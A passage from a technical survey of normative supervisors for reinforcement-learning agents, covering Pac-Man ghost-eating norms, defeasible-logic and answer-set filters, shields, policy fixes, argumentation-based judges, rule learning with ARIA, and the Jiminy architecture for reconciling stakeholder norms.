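Under the vegan norm, the hungry Pac-Man ate about 43 ghosts in 1,000 games instead of about 1,740, and it won just as often. Its average score fell by about 400 points, about 340 of which were bonuses for the ghosts it no longer ate. In the shorter 2021 tests, the same combination ate no ghosts in 100 games. Noothigattu and colleagues' method, which combines a policy trained for points with one trained to comply, averaged 0.03 ghosts per game, so the two approaches perform about equally on this norm.

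Without a supervisor, the safe Pac-Man policy ate only 67 ghosts in 1,000 games and had the same average score as the supervised hungry policy. A designer who cared only about the vegan rule could therefore prevent most violations by hiding from the learner that ghosts are sometimes edible. The supervisor is more useful when the norms change. In the vegetarian version, where only blue ghosts are off limits, the same hungry policy ate no blue ghosts and kept eating orange ones at nearly its old rate. This change required a different norm base but no retraining.

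Neufeld and colleagues also prove that a vegan Pac-Man always has a compliant move unless the two ghosts close in on it from both sides of a corridor or corner, or it is in a dead end and a ghost blocks the only exit. If three or more directions are open, two ghosts can't block them all. The dead-end case came up only once in 2,000 games.

In early tests of the vegetarian version, Pac-Man ate one blue ghost in 100 games. In response, the group defined four spots in the maze as dangerous and forbade Pac-Man to enter them when a ghost was near. It ate no blue ghosts in the next 100 games, and the 2021 paper credits the new rule. But a drop from one ghost to none is very little evidence, and in the 1,000-game test the better-trained agent ate no blue ghosts even without the rule. The group thinks the additional training explains this, but still sees a use for the rule where someone wants a guarantee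 against a rare event.

### Norms that cost the game

Ghosts become edible only after Pac-Man eats a power pellet, so a vegan Pac-Man could avoid eating ghosts by never eating a pellet. The "cautious" norm base forbids it to enter the cells that contain them. Pac-Man doesn't need power pellets to win, but it won only 13.9% of its games with this norm base.

One reason was that the forbidden cells created new dead ends where the ghosts could corner Pac-Man, and Pac-Man would let them catch it rather than eat a pellet that would have saved it. The other was that the supervisor was separate from the policy. The policy had learned in a maze where Pac-Man could go anywhere, so it kept recommending the forbidden cell. The supervisor removed that move, and the second-best option was sometimes Stop. Pac-Man then stood still until something else in the maze changed, often when a ghost arrived.

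Pac-Man obeyed the "over-cautious" norm base and lost every game, because the norms closed off whole regions around the pellets, including the food it needed to win. Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that whether a supervisor should enforce norms even when they prevent the agent from completing its task depends on the application. If a norm base makes the task impossible, an engineer would at least want to find that out in a simulator.

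The last two norm bases in the table add the permissions from the previous section. "All-or-nothing" covers any further ghost, while "switch" covers only ghosts of the same colour. The supervisor needed a record of earlier violations to apply these permissions, so the group added facts such as violated_blue, which stay in the theory for the rest of the game and trigger a defeater.

First offences seemed to become more common under these rules, with 55 and 57 violations compared with about 43 ghosts eaten under the plain vegan norm. Neufeld and colleagues suggest that once the learner could collect points for a second and third ghost, it valued the situations that led to the first one more highly and got trapped more often. This explanation is plausible and would be a warning to anyone who writes a permission that starts with a violation. However, if the true rates for all-or-nothing and plain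 vegan were equal, a gap of this size would appear by chance in roughly one comparison in five. The researchers propose withholding rewards earned by violating a norm, which means connecting the supervisor to the learning process.

On an ordinary laptop, SPINdle took 1.1 milliseconds on average to check a position, and at most 97. Choosing a lesser evil took 45.6 milliseconds on average, because the prover has to run once for each action. These times are fine for Pac-Man, but they come from a world with three moving characters and one or two norms, and the agent has to wait for the supervisor before every move. According to the paper, the method should suit applications that put transparency before speed.

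### From a proof to an explanation

In *Normative Narrator*, Neufeld and van Berkel (2026) rebuilt the supervisor using a different kind of logic program, answer set programming (ASP). The programmer describes a problem with rules, and a solver searches for sets of statements that satisfy them, called answer sets. In *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023) had already encoded the vegan and vegetarian norms this way.

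The narrator computes an answer set for each available action, counts the obligations and prohibitions that the action violates, and allows only the actions with the lowest count. These are the compliant actions if the count is zero and the lesser evils otherwise, so the same procedure finds both. When several actions violate equally many norms, the narrator can compare the values behind those norms, such as safety and duty, and rule out the actions that go against the more important value.

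In the test, a taxi has to deliver passengers but must head for a safe place if a hurricane comes. The passenger wants to go to a hotel in the east, and the taxi drives west. When asked why, the narrator prints the chain of rules: there is a hurricane, a hurricane counts as an emergency, in an emergency the taxi must be at a safe place, and west leads to the shelter. It also lists the norms that driving west violates, including the duty to take the passenger to the hotel, and compares them with the norms that the alternatives would violate. The explanation comes from the derivation that produced the verdict, so it can't have been made up afterwards. It explains why the filter allowed the action, but if several actions pass, the final choice still depends on Q-values, which the proof doesn't explain.

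Over 100 episodes, the taxi without the narrator delivered 98% of its passengers but violated the duty to head for safety about seven times per episode. With the narrator, it never violated that duty and delivered 55%. Some passengers were not delivered because the taxi waited at a safe place until the episode ended. The norms require part of this behavior, but it also looks like the cautious Pac-Man's problem.

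### Shields that engineers compute in advance

Shielding gives an agent some of the foresight that the Vienna filter lacks. Besides the temporal formula, engineers supply a model of how the world can change. Before the agent starts, a program marks the states that breach the formula, then the states from which the agent can't be sure of avoiding those, and keeps working backwards until it finds no more. The resulting shield blocks any action that could lead to a marked state. It would have intervened several moves before the agent was trapped in a corridor with a scared ghost at either end.

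This foresight requires a model and a lot of computation in advance. A shield must also be recomputed for each new norm, whereas the Vienna supervisor can take a new norm between two moves. A strict shield also has no counterpart to the lesser evil. In a game where ghosts might trap Pac-Man after any power pellet, a shield that plans for the worst case could forbid the pellets altogether, with the results seen under the cautious norm base. Probabilistic shields block only actions that are too risky.

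Temporal logic has no operator for obligation. In deontic logic, a violation is Op ∧ ¬p, meaning that p is obligatory and false, and a contrary-to-duty obligation can refer to that violation. A temporal formula can express that p is false, but not that p ought to have been true. Neufeld and colleagues make this comparison only in theory. They did not test a shield in their maze, so their results don't show which method would have led the agent to eat fewer ghosts.

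### Policy fixes

Adam and Eiter (2025), from the same university, combine planning with tolerance for violations in *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*. They consider an agent already in operation that is seen violating a norm nobody had thought of during training. For example, a self-driving car might obey every traffic rule and still overtake cyclists at an unsettling speed. Retraining takes time, and in the meantime the agent needs a "policy fix", a changed policy that violates the norm as little as possible and otherwise stays close to what the agent has learned.

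Let Φ be the norm, t the present moment and p(Φ, s, t′) the penalty for violating Φ in state s at a later time t′. For each possible policy π″, the planner considers every course of events σ that could follow and takes the worst:

cost(π″) = max over σ of Σ p(Φ, s, t′), summed over all t′ > t

The fix is the policy with the lowest cost. If several policies tie, the fix is the one that best matches the ranking of actions in the agent's Q-values. A second version adds up expected reward and penalties so that the agent doesn't freeze when full compliance would keep it from its goal. Adam and Eiter used this second version in their experiments.

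Finding a perfect fix is far too hard for an agent in operation, so the planner looks only k steps ahead and considers only what lies within a distance r of the agent. One part of the program guesses a sequence of k actions, and the other checks whether anything the environment might do in response would lead to a violation. An ordinary logic program would test whether the plan could turn out well, so the check has to be written carefully to test whether it could turn out badly. The agent carries out the first action, and the planner starts again from the new state.

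According to Adam and Eiter, the Vienna supervisor amounts to their planner with k = 1, meaning that it looks only one step ahead. Their results therefore give an idea of how this limit affects compliance. In the game Gardener, an agent crosses a grid to reach a target, and the new norm forbids it to kill the plants and frogs on the way. On large maps with plants only, the original policy killed 11.2 plants on average. With a view of five cells, the planner reduced this to 6.0 by looking one step ahead and to 2.7 by looking six steps ahead.

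The difference was smaller in Pac-Man, at least in the small maze. Over 1,000 games per setting with the vegan norm and two ghosts, one step of foresight cut the number of ghosts eaten per game from 1.65 to 0.02. Six steps didn't lower it further, though the share of games won rose from 91% to 95%. In a larger maze with four ghosts, the unsupervised policy ate 2.28 ghosts per game. One step of foresight reduced that to 0.09 and six steps to 0.03, and wins rose from 78% to 88%. The vegan test of 2022 was evidently easy for a filter that checks only the next move.

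Looking ahead takes the planner extra computing time. In Pac-Man it averaged no more than 54 milliseconds per decision. On the large Gardener maps with frogs, which move at random, looking six steps ahead with a view of five cells took 6.5 seconds per decision, after almost a minute to start up. With four steps and a view of three cells, a decision took about half a second, and the agent killed about as few plants and frogs. All these times come from a 24-core server, so they aren't directly comparable with the laptop figures for SPINdle.

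Adam and Eiter also tried their method outside games, on a simulated network router that stores copies of popular content. One norm forbade keeping news for more than 10 time steps, and the other forbade deleting government content less than 20 steps old. In five simulated runs of 30 seconds, violations of the news norm fell from 271–2,352 per run to 52–128. Violations of the government norm disappeared in four runs. In the fifth they fell only from 95 to 88, because more government content arrived than the router had room to keep. The router's usefulness, measured by how often it had the requested content in store, declined in one of the five runs.

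In this first version, the planner ranked actions using a table of Q-values, which is practical only in small worlds. *OFTEN-DEEPRL* (Lopez-Miguel, Adam and colleagues, 2025) extended policy fixes to agents that use neural networks instead of tables, and built the fixes into the networks' policies. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) point out that someone still has to supply an abstract model of the environment for the planner, and that the method still handles only norms the agent must comply with at every moment. It can handle "never eat a ghost", for example, but not "deliver the passenger within ten minutes".

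## Representing context as arguments about whether a norm applies

In defeasible logic, the taxi's exemption is a rule that blocks another rule. Alcaraz's supervisor, π-NoCCHIO, instead represents the exemption as an argument that the ban on stopping does not apply. Nearby parking is an argument against the exemption. The supervisor determines which arguments to accept using a method that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published in 1995.

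### Arguments and attacks

Dung's argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments, Args, and a relation, R, that records which argument attacks which. It can be drawn as a graph with a dot for each argument and an arrow for each attack. It leaves out what an argument claims and why it attacks another, because whoever builds the framework has already decided that. The remaining problem is to find out which arguments can be accepted together.

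The exact definitions build on each other. Let S be any set of arguments from the framework.

- S is conflict-free if no argument in S attacks an argument in S.
- S defends an argument x if, for every argument y that attacks x, some argument in S attacks y.
- S is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- S is complete if it is admissible and contains every argument it defends.
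- The grounded extension is the smallest complete set.

Every framework has exactly one grounded extension, and in a small graph a person can find it by hand. They accept every argument that nothing attacks, reject every argument that an accepted one attacks, cross out the rejected arguments, and repeat until a round changes nothing.

In an example with four arguments, b attacks a, c attacks b, and d attacks both a and c. Nothing attacks d, so d is in, which puts a and c out. Since c was the only attacker of b, b is also in, and the grounded extension is {b, d}. By defeating c, d restores b, which logicians call reinstatement. A supervisor needs reinstatement to handle exceptions to exceptions, because defeating an exception puts the norm back in force.

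If x and y attack each other and no other argument is involved, the procedure has no unattacked argument to start from, so the grounded extension contains neither. Other definitions are less cautious. For example, a preferred extension is an admissible set that can't be made any larger and stay admissible, and here there are two, {x} and {y}. Alcaraz recommends the grounded extension because it is unique and quick to compute, but prefers other definitions for graphs with cycles of attacks.

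### From a raw state to a verdict

The part of π-NoCCHIO that acts as the normative supervisor is called the judge. It looks at the state that the agent's last action led to and deals with one norm at a time. Several parties contribute the arguments, but the judge puts them all in one pool. For each norm it goes through four steps:

1. It turns the raw state into facts, such as on_road or is_taxi.
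2. It turns facts into arguments by applying constitutive norms. C(is_taxi, "the vehicle is a taxi"), for instance, produces an argument whenever the fact is_taxi is present.
3. It builds a graph from the arguments that bear on this norm and the attacks between them, and computes the grounded extension.
4. It returns −1 if the agent has not complied with the norm and the norm is in the extension. Otherwise it returns 0.

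The norm is itself one of the arguments in the graph. F(stop | on_road), which forbids stopping on the road, enters the graph through a constitutive norm that requires the fact on_road, so a taxi standing in a parking lot produces no such argument and gets a 0. A norm is therefore activated if it appears in the graph, and defeated if it appears there but is not in the extension. The graph does not represent compliance, because the judge reads that directly from the facts.

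In the earlier AJAR framework, by contrast, each judge was responsible for a moral value and counted the surviving arguments for and against it. If two arguments in favour and one against survived, the score was two thirds. Making the norm an argument gives a yes or no instead, which suits rules that an agent must obey better than a score it can trade off.

Constitutive norms can form chains, in which one fact leads to an intermediate fact, which leads to an argument. Alcaraz advises against this because long chains make the arguments hard to design. The person who programs the first step should produce as many facts as possible without guessing how they will be used. Whoever writes the arguments can then pick the facts they need and write a single constitutive norm for each argument. Its condition may combine several facts or require that a fact be absent. For example, the argument "not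 in service" appears whenever no fact shows that the taxi is on duty.

### The taxi, with and without parking

Alcaraz's taxi is again standing on a city road, beside an almost empty parking lot. The first step yields the facts stop, on_road, in_city, is_taxi, in_service and no_traffic. It also yields the facts that the lot is at most 40 metres away and has at least ten free spaces.

The graph for the stopping norm can contain five arguments: the ban itself, "taxi", "parking near", "not in service" and "high-speed road". "Taxi" attacks the ban, and the last three attack "taxi". In this state the taxi is in service and the road is ordinary, so the graph contains only the ban, "taxi" and "parking near".

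Nothing attacks "parking near", so the judge accepts it. It attacks "taxi", which is therefore out. "Taxi" was the ban's only attacker, so the ban is in, and the grounded extension is {parking near, ban}. Because the fact "stop" is present, the taxi is doing what the ban forbids, and the verdict is −1.

Now take the parking away, or leave the lot with only nine free spaces. The constitutive norm for "parking near" no longer applies, and the graph shrinks to "taxi" attacking the ban. Nothing attacks "taxi", so it is in and the ban is out. The taxi has still not complied, but the norm is defeated and the verdict is 0. Other cases work the same way:

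| Who stops on the road | Arguments in the graph | Grounded extension | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private car | ban | ban | −1 |
| Taxi on duty, no parking nearby | ban, taxi | taxi | 0 |
| Taxi on duty, parking nearby | ban, taxi, parking near | ban, parking near | −1 |
| Taxi off duty, no parking nearby | ban, taxi, not in service | ban, not in service | −1 |
| Taxi on duty, on a motorway | ban, taxi, high-speed road | ban, high-speed road | −1 |

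The judge builds a separate graph for F(speeding). In this graph, "no traffic" attacks the norm, but "no exception in cities" attacks "no traffic", so the speed limit still applies. The stationary taxi complies with it.

On a laptop, Alcaraz's Python program took 6 milliseconds on average to compute the grounded extension of a graph with 2,000 arguments and 13,000 attacks. For a graph the size of the taxi's, the time is negligible. However, the 6 milliseconds don't include extracting the facts, and the judge needs a graph for every norm. In a training run of two million steps, the length Alcaraz used, graphs with 2,000 arguments would add more than three hours per norm.

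### Arguments compared with proofs

A proof in defeasible logic already resembles a debate, and both methods give the same verdicts for the taxi. They would also agree if the exemption and the parking argument attacked each other and neither had priority. The ban would not be in the grounded extension, and defeasible logic could not prove it from two unranked rules, so neither method would find the taxi in violation.

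The logical version and the graph differ in what an author has to write. The logical version needed three rules and a ranking, and the third rule had to repeat the ban, because only a rule against stopping can override a permission to stop. In the graph, parking attacks the exemption directly, which is closer to how people talk about exceptions and requires no knowledge of the logic. But the author of a graph has to draw every attack, whereas a theorem prover detects by itself that "stop" and "don't stop" conflict. If an attack is missing (say, from "high-speed road" to "taxi"), the judge will excuse taxis that stop on motorways.

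Revising the norms can show a subtler difference. Suppose the city closes the parking lot to taxis. In the graph, the author adds an argument "lot closed to taxis" that attacks "parking near", and the exemption is restored. In the logic, the obvious addition is another permission:

- r4: is_taxi, lot_closed ⇝O stop

This works on an ordinary road, but it can fail on a motorway. Suppose the norm base also has a rule against stopping on motorways that ranks above the original exemption, r2, but not above r4. Then a closed parking lot would allow taxis to stop on a motorway. The graph avoids this mistake because the closure cancels only the parking argument, and "high-speed road" still defeats the exemption. A careful author can get the same result in the logic by letting the closure block the conclusion that parking is near, or by ranking the motorway rule above r4, but the right revision is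 easier to make in the graph.

The logic can derive new obligations, as when the ban on eating ghosts became a ban on going north, whereas the judge only determines whether a norm on its list applies. Because each norm has its own graph, the graphs also can't show, as the logic can, that two norms conflict or that violating one duty triggers another. To represent a duty triggered by a violation, an author would have to record the violation as a fact, as the Vienna group did in Pac-Man.

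Both methods can explain a verdict. For argument graphs, Alcaraz borrows a procedure from Xiuyi Fan and Francesca Toni and from Annemarie Borg and Floris Bex. It explains why an argument is in the extension by listing the arguments that defend it, and why one is out by listing its attackers that nothing in the extension attacks. For the stop beside the lot, this gives the ban and "parking near", which a program could word as "taxis are exempt, but there was parking nearby". SPINdle's log contains the same information in the form of a list of rules. Alcaraz expects arguments to be easier to follow, but concedes that formal argumentation is hard for non-experts to grasp, and has not tested the explanations on users.

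Attacks are also all-or-nothing. A parking lot 39 metres away cancels the exemption completely, while one 41 metres away has no effect. Several weak reasons against stopping also cannot add up to outweigh one good reason for it. In *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit instead give reasons different weights, estimated by machine learning, and the interaction of these reasons determines whether an action is required, forbidden or permissible. Weights model close calls better, but they are harder to justify to a taxi driver than a rule about parking.

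### Getting the facts right

The judge can only reason about the facts it receives. Besides simple tests, Alcaraz suggests small functions that each produce several facts at once, such as "two cars nearby" and "at most five cars nearby". Extracting facts from images, sounds or text with another AI system takes more computing and is harder to set up.

An error's effect on the verdict depends on where the argument sits in the graph. The judge misses a violation if the system doesn't recognise the parking lot, but if the system doesn't recognise the vehicle as a taxi, the exemption disappears and the judge reports a violation that never happened. Arguments that rest on the absence of a fact are especially fragile. For example, if the record that the taxi is on duty is lost, "not in service" appears in the graph and defeats the exemption.

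When the verdicts train an agent, rare false alarms can do more damage than frequent misses. Suppose the detector randomly misses one parking lot in ten. The taxi's expected violation score for stopping beside a lot is then −0.9 instead of −1. Driving on still scores higher, at 0, so a taxi that puts avoiding violations before reward behaves correctly. But if the detector falsely reports a lot at one in a hundred permitted stops, a permitted stop scores −0.01, which is also worse than 0, and the taxi drives past its customers. Designers can avoid this by letting the agent ignore very small differences, but that wouldn't help with repeated errors. For example, if the detector always misses the same lot, the taxi learns that it may stop there.

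None of Alcaraz's experiments measure such effects, because the taxi grid supplies the facts without error. The thesis describes extracting facts from continuous surroundings as a long-standing open problem that makes it hard to add the judge to AI systems already in use.

### Finding the norms

Someone also has to supply the norms and their exceptions. A manufacturer may be able to pay an expert to write them down. A family with a care robot probably has neither the time nor the expertise, and may forget an exception that matters. Alcaraz therefore proposes to learn these models from records of behaviour, finding the norms first and then their exceptions.

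Norm mining, or norm identification, covers methods for the first step. *Norm mining, identification, and detection* (Alcaraz, Mualla and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies and found gaps in how well the methods scale, adapt and work in real settings. In some of these studies, a software agent watches others, asks them about the rules, or tries actions and sees which are punished. Other methods look for norms in databases, contracts, laws or forum posts.

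Norms are commonly learned from observation by looking for signs of a violation, such as a fine, and working out what the offender did, but this fails where everyone complies. In *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020), Nir Oren and Felipe Meneguzzi instead observe agents that comply. Their method infers each agent's plan and detects when agents consistently avoid a step that would have fitted it. To cope with occasional violations, it counts how often each pattern occurs and applies a threshold.

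Regular behaviour isn't always a norm. Alcaraz points out that people who take the lift to the tenth floor are not obeying a ban on the stairs. Methods that extract norms from text also make errors. Norms Miner, a tool by Daniel Avery and colleagues, finds norms in bug reports for open-source software. Roughly a quarter of what it identified as norms were not norms (a precision of 0.73), and it missed about a quarter of the real ones (a recall of 0.74).

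For π-NoCCHIO, Alcaraz recommends methods that work from existing records and can distinguish personal habits from a group's shared norms. Their ability to track changing norms matters less, because the mining happens only once, before the agent's training.

### Learning the exceptions

For the second step, Alcaraz uses an algorithm called ARIA (Argumentative Rule Induction A-star). Alcaraz, Kaliski and Leturc (2025) introduced it in *An A-Star Algorithm for Argumentative Rule Extraction* as a way to understand "black-box" agents already in use, whose inner workings are too opaque to read. ARIA takes a table of past situations as input. Each row lists the values of some attributes, such as vehicle = taxi, and a label, such as whether the agent performed a certain action. ARIA then searches for an argument graph that reproduces the labels.

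Other programs also learn readable rules from such tables, but many of them handle exceptions awkwardly. *Explainable AI through the Learning of Arguments* (2022) describes one workaround, which is to invent an extra condition for every rule that has an exception. An argument graph can represent an exception simply by adding another attack.

Every attribute–value pair in the table is a possible argument, and an argument called the target represents the label. To predict the label of a new situation, ARIA keeps only the arguments that match the facts and checks whether the target is in the grounded extension. The graph can also include an argument λ, which is kept in every situation and attacks only the target. When λ is included, the target is outside the grounded extension by default, and a fact that attacks λ counts in the target's favour.

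The search starts with a graph that contains only the target. ARIA then considers every graph that differs from the current one by a single attack. It leaves out graphs in which an argument attacks itself, two arguments attack each other, or an argument has no path to the target. It gives each remaining graph x a score, where lower is better:

h(x) = wrong predictions + number of attacks / (number of possible arguments)²

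The second term is always less than 1, so a graph with fewer errors always scores lower than one with more, and the number of attacks only breaks ties. ARIA continues from the graph with the lowest score until it finds one without errors or reaches a set number of rounds. It then returns the most accurate graph it has found.

Suppose a traffic office has labelled 100 stops on the road by whether the ban applied. It applied to 60 private cars and to 10 taxis next to parking, but not to 30 taxis without parking nearby. The target argument, "the ban applies", is wrong for those 30 taxis when used alone. Adding an attack on it from "taxi" exempts all 40 taxis, which is wrong for the 10 next to parking. Adding an attack from "parking near" on "taxi" corrects those 10 errors. ARIA has then found the part of Alcaraz's hand-written graph that these cases involve. It can't find the arguments about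 off-duty taxis or high-speed roads, because the data include no such stops.

A* is a standard search method that ranks candidates by the distance covered so far plus an estimate of the distance remaining. ARIA's score has the same form, with attacks as the distance covered and errors as the estimate, but one attack can correct many errors, so ARIA doesn't guarantee the best possible graph. To save time, ARIA also abandons a branch when a new attack doesn't change which predictions are correct, so it can miss some exceptions. If two facts always occur together and both attack the target, defeating only one changes nothing, so ARIA may never find that defeating both would help.

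Alcaraz compared ARIA with a support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier that doesn't produce readable rules, on six public datasets. Each method learned from 70% of the cases and predicted the rest, and ARIA had 100 rounds to search. Two variants took part as well. One adds arguments for missing facts, which lets a graph express "one or the other, but not both". The other adds arrows for support. These are the average accuracies over ten runs, in percent:

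| Dataset | Cases | SVM | ARIA | ARIA with missing facts | ARIA with support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes in the US Congress | 435 | 95.6 | 95.7 | – | 95.9 |
| Breast cancer | 699 | 95.1 | 94.4 | 95.6 | 94.3 |
| Heart disease | 303 | 57.8 | 79.3 | 78.7 | 70.7 |
| Iris flowers | 150 | 96.0 | 93.3 | 90.9 | 93.5 |
| Wine | 178 | 99.1 | 91.7 | 92.4 | 96.7 |
| Thyroid cancer | 383 | 93.5 | 94.3 | 93.1 | 97.0 |

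Basic ARIA averages 91.5% accuracy and the SVM 89.5%, but ARIA's lead comes entirely from the heart disease dataset, where the SVM did so badly that it may have been set up wrongly. On the other five datasets, the SVM is ahead by two points on average. ARIA does worse on the iris and wine data, which are measurements that it must first divide into six intervals each. The variants are slower than basic ARIA and not clearly better. A small loss of accuracy seems acceptable in exchange for a graph that people can read and correct, but none of these datasets involve norms, so the results show only that ARIA can learn to classify.

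### Dilemmas from the Moral Machine

A test closer to ethics used data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Alcaraz described 200 cases by five attributes each. Three compare the two outcomes by the number of people, children and animals involved, and two record whether those spared in each outcome were crossing legally. ARIA's graph correctly predicted 98.4% of the choices in the test data. If the test data was again 30% of the cases, that is about one mistake in 60.

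In one scenario, the car can spare either two people crossing legally or five crossing illegally. The graph's result is to spare the two. Alcaraz extracts the explanation that they were crossing legally and that the number of children was the same in both outcomes. The variant with support arrows was equally accurate and gave the same result here, but its explanation includes only the legal crossing. A difference in the number of children could override that reason in the basic graph, but nothing can override it in the variant's graph.

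The two graphs therefore differ on an exception, and the accuracy figures give no reason to prefer either. This difference hardly matters for predicting choices, but it could determine who gets hurt if the graph is used as a norm base. A person should therefore review a learned graph before a supervisor uses it, particularly for situations that are rare in the data.

ARIA also learns what people do, which may not be what they are allowed to do. If drivers regularly stop outside a bakery because nobody fines them, ARIA will learn to treat the bakery as an exception to the ban. Labels from a court or a traffic office would avoid this, but they are harder to collect than records of behaviour. Alcaraz tested ARIA and the judge separately and used hand-written graphs for the taxi, so there is no evidence yet on how an agent behaves when its supervisor relies on learned exceptions.

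*Deep Arguing* (2026) learns from raw images as well as tables. Each labelled training case becomes an argument for its own label. It can attack less exceptional cases with a different label and support less exceptional cases with the same one. A neural network suited to the type of data processes the cases, and the system predicts the label whose argument ends up strongest. A method like this could one day both extract the facts and find the exceptions. But its arguments are whole cases, so it can point to an earlier picture that outweighed the others, whereas ARIA can name a specific fact, such as the parking lot.

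A dataset may also mix groups with different views of the same norm. ARIA looks for one graph with as few errors as possible. If 60% of drivers think nearby parking cancels the taxi's exemption and 40% don't, ARIA will learn the majority's view and treat the minority's as noise. It could also learn a view that nobody holds. Suppose a third of drivers would exempt taxis and delivery vans from the ban, another third vans and school buses, and the rest taxis and school buses. Two-thirds of drivers would then exempt each type of vehicle, so the graph with the fewest errors exempts all three, although every driver would exempt only two.

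Alcaraz considers detecting such groups automatically an unsolved problem and has not measured how much they distort ARIA's graphs. If the groups are known in advance, a designer can learn a separate graph for each, but the supervisor must then reach one verdict from graphs that contradict each other.

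## Combining stakeholders who disagree

A taxi company and the police may agree that stopping on the road is forbidden and that a taxi stopped there, next to a parking lot, but still disagree about whether the ban applied. Alcaraz explains this by quoting the philosopher Chaïm Perelman, who held that people in such disputes disagree about which rule applies, which ends matter, what a value means or how to describe the facts, and have not made an error of logic.

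For example, the company might argue that a lot 40 metres away isn't "near" for a passenger on crutches. It might also think the ban exists only to keep traffic moving, so it's pointless on an empty street at night, while the police think it also protects cyclists. Better sensors wouldn't settle either dispute.

In *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023) distinguish disagreements about what a situation counts as, which are normative conflicts, from disagreements about what to do, which are moral dilemmas. Parties have a normative conflict if one considers a conversation blasphemous and another doesn't. They have a moral dilemma if one wants a device to alert the police and another wants it to alert the parents. A normative conflict can cause a moral dilemma, because a party that considers the conversation blasphemous may conclude that the device should alert the police.

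A device can't consult all the parties whenever they disagree, since it may have less than a second to act. Supervisors therefore use stakeholder models, also called avatars. Each is a stored set of rules and arguments that represents one party.

### The Jiminy architecture

Liao and colleagues' Jiminy architecture gives each stakeholder its own norm base, with regulative norms, constitutive norms and permissions. One party may reason from religious rules and another from expected benefits, but Jiminy requires only the resulting norms. The parties share a vocabulary, the observed facts and a list of which statements conflict.

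Jiminy builds arguments by applying norms to the facts. Arguments with conflicting conclusions attack each other, and some types of argument override others. A fact overrides a classification or a duty, and a classification overrides a duty. A permission also overrides a duty, because it expresses an exception. Duties have equal status, so none automatically overrides another.

Jiminy then computes the preferred extensions, the largest sets of arguments that can stand together. If duties from these sets clash, there is a dilemma. Jiminy begins by checking each party's arguments separately. If the parties' duties clash, it tries three remedies in order:

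1. It relates the parties' arguments by putting them all in one graph, where one party's argument can attack another's.
2. It combines the parties' norms, so that a conclusion from one party's norm can trigger a norm of another party.
3. It applies context-sensitive rules about whose view prevails.

Jiminy can stop as soon as no dilemma remains. It then recommends every duty that occurs in at least one extension.

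### A smart speaker hears a threat

In the 2018 version of *The Jiminy Advisor*, the example was a smart home that detects marijuana smoke, and a ranking of moral values settled the disagreement. The 2023 paper introduced the three remedies and uses a smart speaker instead. The speaker's manufacturer is registered in Norway. The speaker collects data on its users, and this data now points to a threat that could cost many lives. Three stakeholders have supplied two norms each:

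| Stakeholder | Norm |
|---|---|
| Law | A manufacturer's devices must comply with the law |
| Law | Anyone doing business in Norway must comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation |
| Household | A device that collects user data must protect its users' privacy |
| Household | A device that finds a serious threat must report it to the authorities |
| Manufacturer | A device that finds a serious threat must collect data without asking for permission |
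| Manufacturer | Being registered in Norway counts as doing business there |

Liao and colleagues specify that protecting privacy conflicts with reporting the threat, collecting data and complying with the law, and that collecting data also conflicts with complying with the law and with the GDPR. In most of these conflicts, each duty attacks the other, but protecting privacy attacks reporting the threat without being attacked in return, and collecting data attacks legal compliance in the same one-way manner. The list is somewhat artificial, since people would usually expect privacy and legal compliance to go together.

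When each stakeholder's norms are considered separately, the law's recommendation is legal compliance and the manufacturer's is collecting data. The GDPR norm doesn't apply yet, because nothing in the law's own norm base establishes that the manufacturer does business in Norway. The household's two norms conflict, and privacy prevails because it attacks the other norm without being attacked in return. Each of the three resulting recommendations conflicts with the other two.

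Relating the arguments leaves two options: collect data and report the threat, or protect privacy. Legal compliance drops out because collecting data attacks it, and the only argument that could defend it, privacy, also conflicts with it.

Combining the norms brings it back. The manufacturer's norm establishes that it does business in Norway, which triggers the GDPR norm. The new GDPR argument attacks collecting data and so defends legal compliance. But Jiminy now has three options to choose from:

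- comply with the law and the GDPR, and report the threat;
- collect data and report the threat;
- protect privacy and comply with the GDPR.

In this case, combining the norms made the dilemma worse. Liao and colleagues also describe a variant in which it helps. They replace the GDPR duty with a permission for companies doing business in Norway not to protect privacy. In their model, this permission defeats both the household's privacy duty and the manufacturer's duty to collect data. Jiminy then recommends complying with the law and reporting the threat, and doesn't need to rank anyone. (It is less obvious why the permission should defeat the duty to collect data. If it didn't, Jiminy would recommend collecting data instead of complying with the law.)

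In the original example, Jiminy applies its rules about whose view prevails. If a device collects data, the law prevails over the manufacturer. If there is a serious threat, the law prevails over the household, but if there is no threat, the household prevails. Here, legal compliance prevails over both privacy and data collection, so Jiminy recommends that the speaker comply with the law and the GDPR and report the threat.

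The duty to report comes from the household's own norm base, where privacy had defeated it. Once the law's argument defeats privacy, the duty to report applies again. Without a threat, the same rules would lead the speaker to protect privacy and comply with the GDPR.

If Jiminy used the grounded extension, as π-NoCCHIO does, no duties would remain after it related the arguments, so it would find no dilemma and stop without recommending anything.

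### What the order of the remedies achieves

Jiminy looks for a solution in the arguments before overruling a party because of its rank. That seems fairer than ranking the parties from the start, and the log shows where the decision was made. But each remedy adds arguments or attacks, and the number of possible extensions grows exponentially. For self-driving cars, Liao and colleagues suggest starting with the parties' separate views and improving the recommendation until time runs out. A car with little time could therefore act on a recommendation that more reasoning would have changed.

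A dilemma can also remain after all three remedies. Jiminy can then either let the device choose freely or select a large set of compatible duties, and the paper doesn't specify which. The paper proves formal properties of the architecture and works through examples, but it doesn't test Jiminy in a device.

Liao and colleagues' Jiminy does prevent a party from using a priority to win the dispute that would give it that priority. Suppose the manufacturer has priority in emergencies, and the parties disagree about whether a power cut is one. The manufacturer could try to settle the disagreement by claiming the priority it has only in emergencies. Jiminy first uses the original priorities to decide whether the power cut is an emergency, then applies any priorities that depend on the answer.

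However, the ranking only compares arguments of the same type, so it can't stop a permission from overriding a duty. If the manufacturer added a permission for its speakers not to protect privacy, that permission would override the household's privacy duty even if the household ranked highest. The remaining protection is that every party's norms are public, so the other parties could object to such a permission before the speaker went on sale.

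### Pooling the arguments in π-NoCCHIO

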